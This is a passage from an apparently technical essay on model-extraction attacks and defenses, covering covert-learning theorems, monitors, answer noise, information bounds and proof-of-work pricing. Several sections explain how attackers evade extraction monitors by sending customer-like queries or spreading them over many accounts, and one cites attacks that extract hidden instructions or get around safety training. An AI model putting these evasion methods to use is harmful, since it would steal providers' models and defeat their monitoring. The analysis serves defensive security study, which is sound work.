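The theorem does not cover a monitor with unlimited computing time, which could tell the attacker's queries from honest ones. A more important restriction is that the results assume inputs made of independent bits, and the bits in photographs and sentences are far from independent. The covert learner for decision trees assumes that honest inputs are uniformly random bits. Karchmer also covers certain other distributions with independent bits, but there the attack works only for functions that depend on about log n of the n bits, or roughly ten out of 1,000.

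A small decision tree is also unlikely to compute a good image classifier or language model. The theorem doesn't directly cover those models, but part of the earlier result still applies. Canetti and Karchmer's learner works for any yes/no function on random bits and finds a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best small tree. If that tree agrees with the model on 90% of inputs and ε is 0.01, a client can covertly obtain a copy with at least 89% fidelity.

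For other classes, a sound and complete monitor may or may not exist. As far as Canetti and Karchmer knew, every query algorithm before covert learning let anyone watching it learn the function too, so an attacker's queries are not automatically disguised. For example, the attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights need many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users don't send. Karchmer's theorem doesn't show that an attacker could hide these inputs. A provider who blocked them would have a defense against known methods of recovering weights, but not yet a proof of security.

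### Extractors who behave like customers

Most attackers don't need to disguise their queries. The positive half of Karchmer's argument requires a model that is hard to learn from random examples of the inputs customers send. By the retraining argument, a model that its owner trained on labeled examples of such inputs is usually not hard to learn this way. The monitor can't distinguish a customer from an attacker who sends ordinary inputs and trains on the answers, so a complete defense, which has to serve customers, must also serve that attacker. For such a model, no defense can be both complete and sound, whether or not LPN is hard.

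That leaves models whose function came from another source, such as a hidden key or a long search, and whose outputs on natural inputs are still hard to predict. Limiting each client's queries can also restrict what an attacker learns, if copying the model takes millions of answers and no customer needs more than a few hundred. But this protection depends on how many examples the attacker can collect and does not rely on the hardness theorem.

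Tests of real monitors are consistent with this. In the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two detectors recognized the traffic of an attack that writes new questions from templates and follows up on the answers, but could hardly distinguish benign traffic from an attack that draws its questions from a fixed pool. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes altering a classifier's answers to hinder distillation, notes that monitors rely on the attacker's inputs being unusual, and that attackers can also evade them by opening many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily match.

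### Noise in the answers

A provider who can't tell attackers from customers can still make every answer slightly less useful. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyze this option in their model privacy framework, which bounds two quantities. The privacy level is the expected error of the best available attack on the hardest target in a class. The utility loss is the average error in the answers that honest users receive. Comparing defenses makes sense only at the same utility loss, because a provider could achieve perfect privacy by returning pure noise, which would be useless to customers.

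Their main theorems assume that attackers and honest users draw their inputs independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, independent random errors do little to protect a linear classifier that returns only labels. The best attack's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, whether the provider uses no defense or flips each label with a fixed probability below ½. For example, if 20% of the labels are flipped, customers get a wrong answer one time in five, but the attacker's copy can still be almost perfect. About 80 of 100 neighboring inputs on the same side of the boundary still have the right label, so the attacker can go with the majority.

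Errors that all point in the same direction are harder to average out. If the provider shifts the classifier's boundary, the attacker learns the shifted boundary, and the copy's error is of the same order as the customers' loss. To raise the copy's error relative to that loss, the provider has to know how the attacker learns. Wang and colleagues design noise that leads an attacker using polynomial regression to fit a polynomial of much too high a degree. The copy's error can then be many times the customers' loss. The proof covers only attackers who use polynomial regression, and they have a strong incentive to use a different method.

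Another test used a hate speech detector trained on about 160,000 sentences. With no defense, an attacker could build a copy with 85% accuracy from 1,000 queries. Randomly shuffling some of the answers hardly hindered the attacker. A constant shift toward the more common class was a much better defense, and the resulting copy gave most sentences the same label.

That success might not last long. Suppose the detector assigns a toxic sentence a 0.8 probability of being toxic, so the odds are 4 to 1. Lowering the log-odds by 2 divides the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so the service returns a probability of 0.35, misleading honest customers into thinking the sentence is probably fine. An attacker who knows the shift can multiply the odds by 7.4 to recover 0.8. An attacker who doesn't know it has to estimate only one number, and a modest set of hand-labeled sentences should be enough for that.

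*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022), an earlier version of this approach, describes conditions under which the attacker and the customers lose exactly the same amount of accuracy. For example, if the provider answers with coin flips in a region containing 20% of inputs, customers get 10% wrong answers. The attacker looks for the function that fits the answers best, but the true model and one that gives the opposite answer throughout the region fit equally well. Choosing between them at random gives an expected error of 10%.

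The attacker's copy can also be more or less accurate than the answers customers receive. In one of their simulations, distorted answers were right for 86% of the queries, but the resulting copy agreed with the true model on 92% of inputs. In another, where the attacker's queries were split very unevenly between the two classes, customers got 98% accuracy and the attacker's copy got 90%. An attacker who knows this would choose more balanced queries.

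### Bits per answer

Another way to get a bound is to count the information in each answer. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, consider an attacker who wants to determine some hidden property T. If each answer reveals at most I bits about T, they argue that reaching an error probability of ε takes at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, even if the attacker adapts each query to earlier answers and has unlimited computing power.

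As stated, this can't be right for every T. Suppose T is a fair coin flip and the model simply reports it. The answer reveals one bit and a single query settles the matter, but for ε = 0.001 the formula demands about ten. The paper's version for a secret with K equally likely values is on firmer ground:

number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I.

For a 128-bit key, one-bit answers and ε = 0.01, the bound requires at least 126 queries. If the key belongs to a pseudorandom function, an efficient attacker won't find it even with a trillion queries. The difference comes from computational hardness, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

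The bound is even less useful for language models, because their answers are long. Suppose an owner has adapted a public model by adding 65,536 secret numbers of 16 bits each, with all values equally likely. With yes/no answers, recovering them exactly would take at least a million queries. But a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16,600 bits, and the bound then allows exact recovery from 63 answers. Real answers reveal much less about the weights, but the guarantee depends on how much less, which is difficult to establish. A useful copy also doesn't need the exact numbers.

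The quality of the copy also depends on what the attacker already knows. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, 1,000 labels carried at most about 3,300 bits, but they produced a much better copy when the attacker started from public weights (and a different network) than from random weights.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven language models, using attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, get around safety training or restore text that a model had been made to forget. The attacks took about 1,000 queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the answers, about 100 with logits as well and a few dozen with visible reasoning. This is good evidence that showing attackers less slows them down, but it is only suggestive for model extraction, which the tests did not include.

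A provider can reveal less about a model by restricting the questions users can ask. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes an interface through which an auditor checks whether a model treats groups fairly. The auditor can ask only a limited number of questions that compare groups, and the paper proves that recovering the model from them is computationally intractable. It also measures how much information the answers reveal. Narrowing 1,000 candidate models to 20, for instance, reveals log₂(1,000/20) ≈ 5.64 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the model. The proof covers only exact identification, so an approximate copy might still be feasible. The interface is also unsuitable for customers who are paying for predictions, though it is enough for an auditor.

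### Making queries expensive

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) leave the model's answers unchanged but require clients to solve a puzzle before seeing them. The client must find a string that, when attached to a text from the server, gives a hash (a short scrambled digest) beginning with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the client's work, while the server can check the result by computing one hash.

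To set k, the provider trains a group of models on its own data and measures how much they disagree about each query, since more disagreement suggests that the answer reveals more. It adds up these scores for each user and subtracts the total for a typical customer after the same number of queries. The required time grows as 1.0075^x, where x is this difference, so it doubles each time x rises by about 93.

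This defense tries to increase the attacker's computing time, and it assumes that the attacker's inputs are unusual enough to trigger the increase. When an attacker queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with 30,000 images from another dataset, the time needed rose from 494 to 86,185 seconds, a factor of 174. Honest users waited at most twice as long as before. The defense is weakest against attackers with the best data. An attacker with 8,000 suitable images needed only 163 seconds instead of 132, and got a copy with 91.7% accuracy.

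Dziedzic and colleagues also considered attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, which keeps each account's total low. For such attackers, they suggested charging for each query separately, but left building and testing this to future work.

Even when the puzzles work as intended, they slow extraction but don't prevent it. The attacker had a copy with 87.8% accuracy after 86,185 seconds, or about one day, of computing. In cryptography, adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the honest user, so the owner can make the attack infeasible on any budget. A proof-of-work scheme can't do this against an attacker who looks like a customer, because a puzzle hard enough to stop the attacker would stop customers too.

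Whether a higher price deters an attacker depends on what the copy is worth to them. If the price rises by a factor of 100, a $10 attack costs $1,000, which may well discourage someone who could get a better model by having the data labeled for $2,000. A $10,000 attack would cost $1 million, but that is still far less than the $100 million training run a competitor would otherwise need.
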